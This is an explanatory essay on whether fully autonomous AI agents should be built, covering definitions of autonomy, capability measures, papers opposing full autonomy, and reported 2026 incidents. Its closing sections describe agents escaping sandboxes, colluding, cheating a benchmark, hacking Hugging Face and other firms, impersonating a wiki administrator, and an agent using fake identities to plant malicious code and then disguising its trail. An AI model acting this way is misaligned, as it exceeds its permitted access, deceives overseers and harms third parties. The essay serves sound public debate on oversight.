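# Whether fully autonomous AI agents should be built at all

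## What is a fully autonomous AI agent, and who says it should not be built?

An AI agent is a computer system, built on an AI model, that plans and takes several steps towards a goal using tools such as a web browser, an email account, a program that runs code or a payment card. A chatbot just answers a question, while an agent given the same question may look things up, fill in forms, write software or spend money before it reports back. At the end of 2024, companies began in earnest to market agents built on large language models, the text-producing models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

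An agent's autonomy is how much it decides and does without human direction or approval. Some researchers argue that developers may build semi-autonomous agents, which act by themselves within limits that people set and can still change, but should never build fully autonomous ones. Their opponents reply that full autonomy is too valuable to give up, that human oversight is often a formality anyway, or that nobody could enforce a ban. Much of this disagreement is about risk and value, but a good deal of it comes from people meaning different things by "fully autonomous", and the arguments are hard to weigh without separating those meanings.

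### How an agent works

Suppose someone buys a pair of boots that turn out to be too small and types into an agent, "Send these back and order the next size up." The model at the centre of the agent only takes in text and produces text, so the ordinary software around it, which developers call the scaffold or the harness, has to carry out the actions. The scaffold sends the model the customer's request, along with a list of available tools and the format for calling each one. The model responds with a line that calls a tool, such as a search of the customer's email for the order number. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model. In the next two rounds, the model calls tools to open the shop's returns page and fill in the form. The loop continues until the model produces a message that the job is done or the scaffold cuts it off, say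 after fifty steps.

Suppose the shop has sold out of the larger size in brown. The model might produce an order for black boots, an order for the brown pair from another shop at £30 more, or a question to the customer. The model's training has some influence over which, but whoever wrote the scaffold could also have settled the matter in advance by deciding whether it asks the customer before every payment, only before payments over £20, or never. The autonomy differs in each case even though the model and the boots are the same, so it makes little sense to ask how autonomous a model is on its own.

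Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, define an agent as S = (M, H, E, U): the model, the harness, the environment in which its actions take effect, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Any test result applies to the whole combination. The designers of SWE-agent, a coding agent, showed this early on when they materially changed a model's performance by changing the commands and feedback available to it. Zhu and Cai object that the phrase "more agentic" lumps together a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer task and an environment with higher stakes, although none of these implies any of the others. For example, someone can give a weak model full access to their systems and a strong one no authority to act. A basic harness is also easy to write, which could make a ban hard to enforce.

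### How long a task agents can finish alone

The usual measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its staff time skilled people on a collection of mostly software tasks, run the models on the same tasks, and work out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. A horizon of three hours refers to tasks that take a person three hours, however long the model needs. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the 50% time horizon at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On METR's original chart the horizon doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot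 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, leaving little evidence for an upper limit. The human times are also uncertain. METR averages the successful human attempts at each task and treats the average as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, tested the effect of errors in those averages. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timings were off by as much as one person typically differs from another. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single point on it, though the reanalysis could not test whether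 METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could also distort the trend.

Equal multiples on the chart are also not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but it rises steadily outside that range. A model therefore gets from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

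The kind of task on the list is a more serious limit for anyone deciding how far to trust an agent. Lee points out that the tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while real jobs depend on other people and on goals that change partway through. METR's staff have tried to respond in their latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on 20 November 2026 and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

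Figures from actual work support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed without human help at tasks the company's own researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. More important for autonomy than these percentages, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to fix, so the agents often need close supervision.

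In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam applies a stricter standard to this sort of data, requiring an agent to succeed four times out of five. He calculates that the tasks then shrink to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. METR's chart at the same 80% standard gives around 4 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, and extrapolating it to current models gives figures 33 times Naam's for OpenAI and 41 times his for Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and Google has published only one snapshot. METR's staff expected some gap, perhaps as much as tenfold, because they time generally skilled programmers and specialists work faster, but the gaps Naam finds are much larger.

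Both sets of numbers can be right, because by late 2026 agents could finish a good share of well-specified tasks that take a person hours, but were dependable only on tasks that take minutes. Neither number measures how long someone can safely leave an agent alone. Zhu and Cai explain that the human time stands in for a task's complexity, and that many uses need a success rate above 50%. A horizon measures an agent's capability, and a developer can still give a great deal of autonomy to an agent whose record doesn't justify it.

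### The Hugging Face paper

The plainest case against building fully autonomous agents is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. They published it in February 2025 and revised it that October. They collected product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and earlier research, and sorted the claimed benefits and harms under fourteen values such as safety, privacy and trust. They concluded that the more control users give to an agent, the more risk people face, though whether the fourteen entries show this is a separate question. They report no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and they think semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefits and risks. They also think that if anyone builds artificial general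 intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work, humans should keep some control over it.

To say where the line falls, they adapt a scale of five levels. The boots show what each level would look like.

| Level | What the model does | Who controls what | With the boots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that has no effect on how the program runs | Human controls everything | Summarises the shop's returns policy |
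| Router | Picks between paths that a programmer wrote | Human: how each function works. System: when it runs | Sends the message to the returns desk or the sales desk |
| Tool call | Picks a tool and the inputs to it | Human: what the functions are. System: how they run | Fills in one returns form |
| Multi-step agent | Decides which step comes next and whether to carry on | Human: which functions exist. System: which to use, when and how | Runs the whole return and reorder |
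| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | System | Writes and runs a program that searches forty shops for the size |

It makes sense to reserve the top level of the scale for agents that can write and run code. Up to the fourth level, someone has listed every action the agent can take and can remove any of them. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers can, for example, block communication with third parties. An agent that can write and run code can make new tools, so the list no longer describes what it can do. Developers may then fail to foresee a breach because the tool behind it did not exist when they designed the safeguards.

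The paper defines the fully autonomous agents it opposes in two ways, which cover very different sets of machines. The introduction describes them as systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". In the table, a model is fully autonomous if it creates and executes new code, with no condition about constraints, and the entry for who is in control is "System".

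On the table's definition, ordinary coding agents are already fully autonomous. An agent that fixes a bug by writing a test, running it, getting an error and trying again has created and executed new code, and software developers use such agents all day. OpenAI puts its median researcher's use of coding agents at $2,400 a day in October 2026, at list prices. A rule against building fully autonomous agents would therefore ban one of the most heavily used kinds of agent, and its defenders would have to show that people had lost control of all of them. In most cases people plainly haven't, because the programmer who runs a coding agent usually decides which files it can reach, whether it has a network connection and when it stops. People now control these agents by restricting their environment rather than their list of tools, and the table omits this when it gives only "System".

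The introduction's definition avoids this result but depends on the phrase "beyond predefined constraints", which can be read in two ways. It might describe an agent that breaks out of limits someone set for it. No developer sets out to build that, so the rule would amount to a demand for better security. Or it might describe an agent for which nobody set any limits, which a developer could choose to build or not. The second reading is more useful, and it fits the paper's next sentence, where the worry is that "complete freedom" to create and run code opens the way to overriding human control. Elsewhere Mitchell and colleagues describe full autonomy as people having ceded all human control, without mentioning code. That description is probably closest to what they object to, though it differs greatly from the definition in their table.

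### The Luleå paper

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, Luleå University of Technology, Sweden, July 2025) argues that the danger lies in an agent's goals. It borrows three levels of autonomy that Bernard Zeigler set out in 1990. A system at level 1 achieves the objectives people set for it. A system at level 2 can also adapt to changes in its environment, and one at level 3 can develop its own objectives. The boots agent that copes with a sold-out size is at level 2. It would reach level 3 if it set out, unasked, to replace the customer's wardrobe. The paper defines fully autonomous AI as AI at level 3 "without responsible human oversight".

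They support the thesis with twelve arguments, including existential threat, inherited bias, job losses and the tendency of some models to get around controls in tests. They answer six counterarguments and reject the idea that the prohibition might lapse after some number of years, because several of their reasons have no time limit.

The definition makes the thesis hard to dispute. With the terms substituted, the thesis is that AI that develops its own objectives must not go without responsible human oversight. Very few people would defend irresponsible oversight, or none, for such a machine. Someone could object that human interference makes results worse in certain tasks, so the responsible course is to keep people out. The Luleå group could reply that interference of that kind was never responsible oversight. If counterexamples can be dismissed so easily, the thesis is close to true by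 definition. The group does not commit itself on which oversight counts as responsible, and writes that developers and other stakeholders should work out how to implement oversight in each use.

Adewumi and colleagues also don't ask anyone to stop building. They say they are "not against autonomous AI" and close with a call for oversight. Their section on security describes responsible human oversight as essential for fully autonomous AI, which contradicts their own definition, since an agent with such oversight isn't fully autonomous. When they rebut the claim that full autonomy is unattainable, they recommend oversight "especially for level 3 autonomous AI". Taken literally, their position would allow an agent that develops its own objectives as long as someone responsible oversees it. That is much more permissive than the Hugging Face table, which would rule out a bug-fixing agent, even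 though the two papers' titles sound like the same demand.

They also write that an autonomous weapon at level 2, which cannot develop its own objectives, is already enough of an existential threat if no responsible human oversees it. If so, the danger comes from the weapon's power and the lack of oversight, regardless of who chose its goal.

### Four tests that come apart

"Fully autonomous" therefore covers at least four separate properties.

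- The code test asks whether the agent writes and runs its own code.
- The goals test asks whether it sets its own objectives.
- The stop test asks whether it has got beyond any human's power to halt it.
- The limits test asks whether it acts without bounds on the domain it works in or the resources it can use.

The Hugging Face table uses the code test, and the Luleå paper uses the goals test. The limits test best fits the phrase "beyond predefined constraints", and the stop test best fits the language about ceding all control.

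Researchers who grade autonomy disagree about whether a user can stop a fully autonomous agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels based solely on the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. At the top level, which it calls "fully autonomous", the agent takes no input from the user, but the user still has activity logs and an emergency off-switch. An agent can therefore be fully autonomous on this scale and fail the stop test. The essay also treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is and how many tools it has. An agent that only does sums can run unsupervised in the background, while one with many powerful tools may check with its user before each step.

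Four cases show how far the tests diverge.

| | Writes and runs its own code? | Sets its own goals? | Beyond human power to stop? | Without limits on domain and resources? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed coding assistant | Yes | No | No | No |
| Personal agent with a bank account | Not necessarily | Partly, if the instructions are open-ended | No, but a payment may clear first | No, the balance is a limit |
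| Planetary rover | No | No | No, but the command arrives late | No |
| Agent that pays for its own servers | Yes | Largely | Quite possibly | Largely |

A sandbox is a sealed-off part of a computer where a program can access other files or the internet only as far as someone has allowed. A coding assistant inside one meets only the code test. Its user sets the task and can shut it down, and its mistakes stay in the sandbox until a person takes the result out. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* acknowledges that careful development of even the most autonomous agents on its scale may be justified in such a closed environment.

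The personal agent with a bank account may never write code. It can pay bills by calling a payment tool that its developer supplied, which makes it a multi-step agent on the Hugging Face scale, one level below the kind that Mitchell and colleagues say should not be built. They point out that an agent with such a connection could drain the account. The code test therefore forbids the sandboxed assistant but allows an agent that could lose someone's savings. The goals test is also unreliable here. An agent told to pay the gas bill has no choice of objective, while one told to look after the household's money can choose nearly all of its objectives, and both may run identical software.

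A Mars rover is a useful test of definitions of full autonomy, though it need not contain a language model. Adewumi and colleagues cite a NASA definition of autonomy as the ability to function independently to achieve goals. A rover needs that ability because radio signals take minutes to reach it, so nobody on Earth can stop it in time if it rolls towards a rock. If losing real-time control were enough to make a machine fully autonomous, a rover would count. Few people would want to prohibit one, because scientists choose where it goes, engineers can eventually halt it, its range and battery power are limited, and there are no people on Mars for it to hurt.

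A prohibition seems designed for the fourth case. Suppose someone sets up an agent to earn money online and use it to rent the computers it runs on. It would almost certainly write and run code. A person gave it the first goal, but "keep yourself running" is so open-ended that the agent would set nearly all its later objectives itself. Once the agent pays its own hosting bill, the owner may be unable to shut it down. A hosting company could cut it off if the company knew what it was hosting and the agent had not rented space elsewhere. The agent's budget would grow with its earnings. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* notes that Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 treated a system's ability to generate its own revenue as one marker of higher risk. The essay adds that an agent that needs a single approval from its user to start earning is not much safer than one that needs none.

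Of the four tests, stopping and limits come closest to the reasons opponents of full autonomy give. These opponents object to agents that override human control or act beyond the reach of human safeguards, and an agent can do either without writing code or choosing its own goals. (The signatories of the Pro-Human AI Declaration avoid the definition and seek to ban particular dangerous abilities instead.) The thesis most worth debating is therefore that nobody should build an agent over which no human keeps effective control. This is narrower than the title of the Hugging Face paper suggests, and much harder to dismiss. It would allow a sandboxed assistant but rule out an agent that pays for its own servers.

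This definition depends heavily on the word "effective". The bank customer who discovers a bad payment the next morning had an off-switch all night but didn't know it was needed. An office worker who approves two hundred of an agent's requests a day also has one, but may be doing what *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* calls "meaningless rubber stamping". On this definition, an agent can become fully autonomous without any change to its model, scaffold or permissions, because the person in charge has stopped paying attention.

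## Does risk rise with each increase in autonomy?

Wherever opponents of full autonomy draw the line, they need a reason to draw it, and the usual one is that agents grow more dangerous as people hand over control. Mitchell and colleagues argue this most directly. Set out as premises, their case looks roughly like this:

1. Each step up their five-level scale gives the system some control that a person had before.
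2. The more control people give up, the greater the risk to them, above all to their safety.
3. At the top level people have given up all control, which brings many foreseeable harms and no clear benefit.
4. Semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefit and risk.
5. Nobody should build a system when an alternative with a better balance is available.

So developers should not build fully autonomous agents. Mitchell and colleagues never state the principle about better alternatives, but the conclusion needs it.

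Rising risk alone does not determine where to stop. If risk simply grew at every level, the same reasoning would favour a router over a multi-step agent and a plain chatbot over a router. Stopping just short of full autonomy makes sense only if the risk jumps or the benefits run out at that level. Mitchell and colleagues claim both. They say the risk jumps when agents write their own code, and they base their claim about benefits on an analysis of fourteen values.

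### How the fourteen values were rated

Mitchell and colleagues drew their fourteen values from the benefits that people repeatedly claimed for agents, then judged how each value fares as autonomy increases. They used one mark for risks that come from the underlying model and so exist at every level of autonomy, another for risks that grow with autonomy, and a third for values where autonomy brings both risks and opportunities. Some values have two marks.

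| Rating | Values |
|---|---|
| Risk grows with autonomy | Flexibility, privacy, safety, security |
| Risk comes from the model and grows with autonomy | Accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust, truthfulness |
| Mixed | Assistiveness, efficiency, relevance |
| Risk comes from the model, and the effect of autonomy is mixed | Equity, sustainability |

That makes nine values for which risk rises with autonomy and five for which the pattern is mixed. A longer table in the paper's appendix has the same totals but moves equity into the nine and humanlikeness into the five. The swap hardly affects the conclusion, but it reflects the fact that the ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Mitchell and colleagues do not report counting harms at each level or checking whether different raters would agree. They call the list a starting point for ethical deliberation, which is fair, and it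 would be a mistake to treat the nine-to-five split as a score.

Some of the nine are also weaker than they look. Trust gets its rating because the risks to accuracy, consistency, flexibility, privacy, safety, security and truthfulness grow, so it counts seven other entries a second time. On humanlikeness, Mitchell and colleagues write that even the simplest systems can seem uncannily human and that every level carries the same benefits and risks, which seems like a reason to call the risk constant. They also say that more autonomy makes an accurate system more useful, which seems to make accuracy a mixed value.

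The entries for flexibility, privacy, safety and security are the most convincing, because each explains how the harm could happen. An agent with access to someone's phone conversations and social media accounts could publish intimate details without consent. An agent that can click and type as its user does can delete files or spend money without setting off any alarm, because its actions look like the user's own. Individually harmless actions can also combine into a harmful one that nobody thought to forbid.

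The claim of "no clear benefit" is harder to accept. Mitchell and colleagues themselves say that assistiveness increases with every level, that accurate systems could make people more efficient as autonomy grows, and that agents might find environmental solutions humans would not foresee. Their appendix lists "complete automation of complex processes" among the benefits of full autonomy. They may mean that full autonomy adds nothing worth having beyond what a semi-autonomous agent provides. That argument would be reasonable, but it requires comparing the top two levels on the same tasks, which the paper does not do.

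### How small errors add up over a long job

A better argument for the link between autonomy and risk is that errors cascade in multi-step agents, as Mitchell and colleagues mention. This argument doesn't depend on ratings. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets 100 steps in a row right is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

Zhu and Cai apply the same formula to whole tasks. If an agent succeeds with probability p each time, it succeeds k times in a row with probability p^k. On τ-bench, a test in which agents serve retail and airline customers under a company's rules, agents succeeded on every repeated attempt much less often than on a single attempt.

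Now add a person who reviews the work after every ten steps. The agent gets through ten steps cleanly 90.4% of the time, which leaves 9.6% of segments with at least one fault. If the reviewer catches and fully repairs 80% of the faulty segments, each segment ends up correct 98.1% of the time, and all ten do so 82% of the time. In general, with segments of m steps and a reviewer who catches a share c of the faulty ones, the chance that the whole job ends up correct is

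[p^m + c(1 − p^m)]^(k/m).

The result depends heavily on the reviewer.

| 100-step job | Chance that everything ends up correct |
|---|---|
| 99% per step, no reviewer | 37% |
| Reviewer catches 20% of faulty segments | 45% |
| Reviewer catches 80% but fully repairs only half of those | 55% |
| Reviewer catches 80% but spoils 2% of the sound segments | 68% |
| Reviewer catches 80% and repairs them fully | 82% |
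| 99.9% per step, no reviewer | 90% |

How often real reviewers catch faults is a separate question, but a reviewer who catches one in five helps little. The bottom row shows that the amount of supervision does not determine the risk by itself. A tenfold cut in the agent's error rate does more than a good reviewer, so a reliable agent working alone can do better than a less reliable one under careful supervision. Both do worse on longer jobs. Over 1,000 steps, the good reviewer raises the 99% agent's chance of success only to about 15%, while the 99.9% agent working alone has a 37% chance.

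These figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors often cluster because an agent has misread the task. Suppose an agent misunderstands one job in ten and gets 10% of that job's steps wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. It still averages 99% accuracy per step, yet it completes about 90% of jobs without error. Zhu and Cai warn that correlated failures can make reliability worse than the formula suggests, but in this example they make a clean run more likely. The harm is concentrated in the one bad job, which contains about ten mistakes, all from the same misunderstanding.

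Correlated errors do more damage when the reviewer shares the agent's mistake. Zhu and Cai point out that a critic that sees the same misleading context as the agent is not an external check. Their point is about AI critics, but it largely applies to a person who reads only the agent's own summary. If the agent has relied on a forged invoice and the reviewer looks at the same invoice, even a careful reviewer has almost no chance of catching the error.

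The assumption of complete repair matters even more. Under it, a single review at the end that catches and repairs 80% of faulty jobs gives an 87% chance of a correct result, which is higher than with ten reviews along the way. In practice, frequent checks are usually better, because by step 100 the agent may have sent the wrong figures to three hundred customers, and nobody can unsend them. A check every ten steps can catch mistakes before they spread. Where every step is reversible, as in a draft document or a copy of some code, a single review at the end may well be enough.

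The formula also counts any mistake as a failure, but an agent that runs its own tests can find and fix some of its mistakes. The risk therefore grows with the number of consequential steps an agent takes before anyone could catch and undo an error. Greater autonomy and longer tasks both increase that number, while isolating the agent from live systems reduces it.

### Autonomy, capability and access

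Mitchell and colleagues' appendix table mixes autonomy with other factors, such as access, in its fully autonomous column. Under privacy, the column lists "unrestricted data access" across all available sources, and under flexibility, it lists a complete breakdown of security boundaries. Yet a coding agent in a sandbox with no personal data also belongs in that column. Those entries are alarming because of the agent's access, and a developer chooses how much access to give.

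Zhu and Cai distinguish three dimensions. Delegated authority is what the agent may do, from recommending an action to carrying it out. Temporal persistence is whether its goals, memory and permissions outlast a single task. Environmental coupling is how directly its actions affect the live world rather than a copy that someone can reset. A short request to a live bank can have greater consequences than a week of work in a simulator. Zhu and Cai suggest that a laboratory agent limited to approved procedures behind safety interlocks may be more trustworthy than an agent that seems less autonomous but has unrestricted network access and passwords.

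Mitchell and colleagues could reply that autonomy and access usually come together. Someone who wants an agent to work unattended for hours will tend to give it email, files and a browser, because it would otherwise keep stopping to ask. Zhu and Cai's review lends this some support. The evidence they find that agents can act in more places is stronger than the evidence that anyone can reliably check, authorise or reverse what they do. Risk may often rise with autonomy in practice without always doing so, and in that case a rule about access might achieve much of what a rule about autonomy would.

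Risk does rise with autonomy in a narrower case, where an agent keeps the same model, tools and task but loses a competent person who was checking its work. The agent gets no better, and some errors the person would have caught now get through. The exception is when the person was introducing more errors than they removed.

### Driverless taxis

Human drivers make many errors, and driving is the clearest case in which removing the human has made things safer. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of an expected 58. Crashes with any injury were down by 82%. That reduction was 90% in San Francisco and 65%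 in Los Angeles, and 96% for collisions at intersections compared with 48% for rear-end collisions.

Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes the underlying data, takes the crashes from reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and uses methods that have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. It compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk and tired ones, and a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. It adjusts for where in a city its cars drive but not for the time of day, the human figures exclude freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow. It also raises the human rate of injury crashes because people don't report an estimated 32% of them to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would still be about 74%, and the figure for serious injuries has no such correction. These problems could not easily account for a gap this large.

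So the premise that giving up control always increases risk is false. Mitchell and colleagues state it without exceptions, and they include self-driving cars among autonomous systems. But the taxis don't refute their conclusion, because a Waymo car is not fully autonomous in the sense that matters most. The passenger picks the destination, and the company picks the streets and can take the cars off the road. The figures also compare the cars with human drivers. Testing the claim about semi-autonomous agents would require comparing the same car with and without a person ready to take over.

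Extending the result to general agents would be a mistake. Driving is one task with an easily counted outcome, and decades of police records provide a human baseline. Waymo assesses each software release before it goes on the road, and that assessment can then be checked against crash figures. An agent that answers email and moves money has no agreed unit like the mile and no human baseline, and much of the harm it does may go unreported. It also reads text from strangers, some of whom will try to hijack it. The taxi results support handing over control where someone has gathered evidence like Waymo's. Zhu and Cai recommend much the same for agents. Under what they call "justified delegation", an agent gets more scope only as evidence accumulates that people can limit its authority, detect its failures and recover from them.

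### The nuclear false alarm

Mitchell and colleagues end with a Cold War lesson about "the risks of ceding human control to autonomous systems". They write that in 1980 computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, that bomber crews rushed to their stations, and that the error came to light only because people checked one warning system against another. However, the article they cite (UPI, 2019) is about a false alarm on 9 November 1979.

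Both alarms happened. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) show that in 1979 software simulating a Soviet attack somehow got into the live display at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. According to UPI, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard by phone that more than 2,000 missiles were on their way and was preparing to contact President Carter when he learned in another call that the early warning systems were reporting nothing.

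The alarm of 3 June 1980 had a different cause. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed 2 missiles launched from submarines and then 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from the declassified records, reports that the same screens showed 2,020 land-based missiles a few minutes later. The number and the bomber crews' response both fit 1980, so the date in the paper's text is defensible, but its footnote cites the wrong incident. The two incidents are easy to confuse. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, for example, dates Brzezinski's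 call to June 1980.

The mix-up does little harm to the argument. A more serious problem is that in 1980 the computers gave wrong information to people who still made the decisions. Hart and Goldwater (1980) wrote in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, their report to the Senate, that only trained personnel could direct any response to a warning. According to UPI, the Pentagon's command network could automatically order some preparations for war, including putting bombers in the air, which would mean that the machines had some control in 1979. But neither account describes a computer with authority to fire missiles. The episode is therefore better evidence for keeping people in charge than for what happens when they are not.

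The 1980 false warning supports human checking only where the checker has a separate source of information. Hart and Goldwater report that the command posts recognised the warning as false within minutes because the satellites and radars showed no launches, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The officers had a second source of information that did not pass through the faulty chip. Without it, they would have been in the same position as the reviewer with the forged invoice.

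They were also slower to act on what they knew than the paper's account suggests. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, NORAD declared three minutes after the first warning that no sensor had detected anything. Eleven minutes later an officer at the Pentagon called a conference to evaluate the threat, and ten minutes after that he raised it a level, which brought in more senior officials. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. On 6 June the fault recurred while engineers were trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The reconstruction concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", because people follow checklists, and the checklists were written on the assumption that an attack could come at any minute.

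Investigators disagreed about how close this came to disaster. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war, while the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The repairs cost more than $16 million. NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack, and installed a screen that let its staff see for the first time what they were sending to everyone else. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with the direct feed from the sensors before sending crews to their aircraft.

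## Have agents already escaped human control?

The officers who handled the false warnings of 1980 had faulty equipment, but they could still decide how to respond. Opponents of fully autonomous agents worry most about what researchers call loss of control, when people can no longer steer, limit or stop a system. Until recently, researchers could support this concern only with theory and laboratory tests, but since the summer of 2026 they have also had real incidents to cite.

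Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. On 21 September 2026 the panel published a brief on AI agents, its first on a single theme. As Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reported, Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions that could together lead to loss of control, and that all three had now come together outside a laboratory:

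- The agent has a misaligned goal, meaning one that differs from what its developers or users intended. The goal need not be hostile. An agent trained to earn high scores may pursue the score by means nobody wanted.
- The agent has the capability to pursue that goal.
- The environment allows it, for instance because the agent has a network connection or nobody is watching.

The case against full autonomy is that anyone who builds an agent without limits deliberately gives up control of its environment. Developers cannot yet guarantee that an agent's goals match theirs, and they are working hard to make agents more capable, so the environment is the condition they can most easily control.

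This makes the third condition sound more dependable than it is. A more capable agent is better at finding openings that people overlooked, so an environment that holds a weak agent may not hold a stronger one. Developers also run agents in large numbers. If one run in a thousand ends in an escape and the runs are independent, a developer who starts 1,200 runs has about a 70% chance of at least one escape. If the agents can exchange messages, one agent's discovery can help the others.

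### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark built from real security weaknesses in software. It meant to isolate the agents from one another in sandboxes, but about 1,200 of them found an illicit way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them worked together to attack Hugging Face, the company whose researchers had written the paper against fully autonomous agents. The figures come from METR's investigation, published on 26 August, and a commentary by Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, both quoted in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026).

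The agents reached Hugging Face's internal systems. According to the UN panel, they also gained unauthorised internet and administrator access, and their activity extended to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Cotra learned that they had worked out a general way of cheating that would give them the answer to any task in the benchmark. She had expected to find them trying to steal the answers to their tasks.

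According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI then moved to contain them. Until then, its staff didn't know they needed to act, and another company suffered the damage.

METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, which makes its account more trustworthy. But METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July and left out some earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI's handling of the investigation. There is less independent evidence about those parts. The UN's news service gives a wider range of dates for the hack, "between May and July", which probably includes some of the earlier activity.

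### Other incidents in 2026

An earlier episode came to light only in September. OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. From 26 May they made some edits under the name of a wiki administrator. According to Techdirt, OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months without disclosing it.

Anthropic and Meta also admitted to incidents after OpenAI did. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* (September 2026) reports that both companies' agents hacked other companies after getting internet access by mistake during tests. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, but Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that the tests dated back to April, so at least some of the activity went undisclosed for months. Anthropic paused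 some of its training and built a tool that monitors a model's actions and blocks apparent attempts to escape. Meta said it was still investigating.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident during cybersecurity testing, according to its report, which Techdirt quotes. An agent tried to get malicious code into open-source software in public use, and used several invented identities to persuade one of its maintainers to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered taking on another identity. It also sent messages and files, some of them harmful, to real people, which AISI said it had never seen before. AISI's own security alert caught the agent, whereas the first public report of the July incident came from the company under attack.

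### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Much of the press coverage described these agents as "going rogue". Glyn Moody, in the Techdirt article, calls the phrase an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides the important issues. He doesn't dismiss the incidents, and his article also covers researchers' calls for a slowdown. A more sceptical argument is that the incidents mostly show people running tests badly.

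The Anthropic and Meta cases fit this reading well. People gave the agents internet access by mistake during cybersecurity tests. The agents did what such tests ask, which is to break into systems, but the systems belonged to real companies. On this reading, Bengio's second and third conditions are enough to explain what happened, even if nothing was wrong with the agents' goals, and the obvious remedy is to check the network settings. Even the UN panel, which is far from sceptical, thinks the immediate lesson of the Hugging Face attack is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity.

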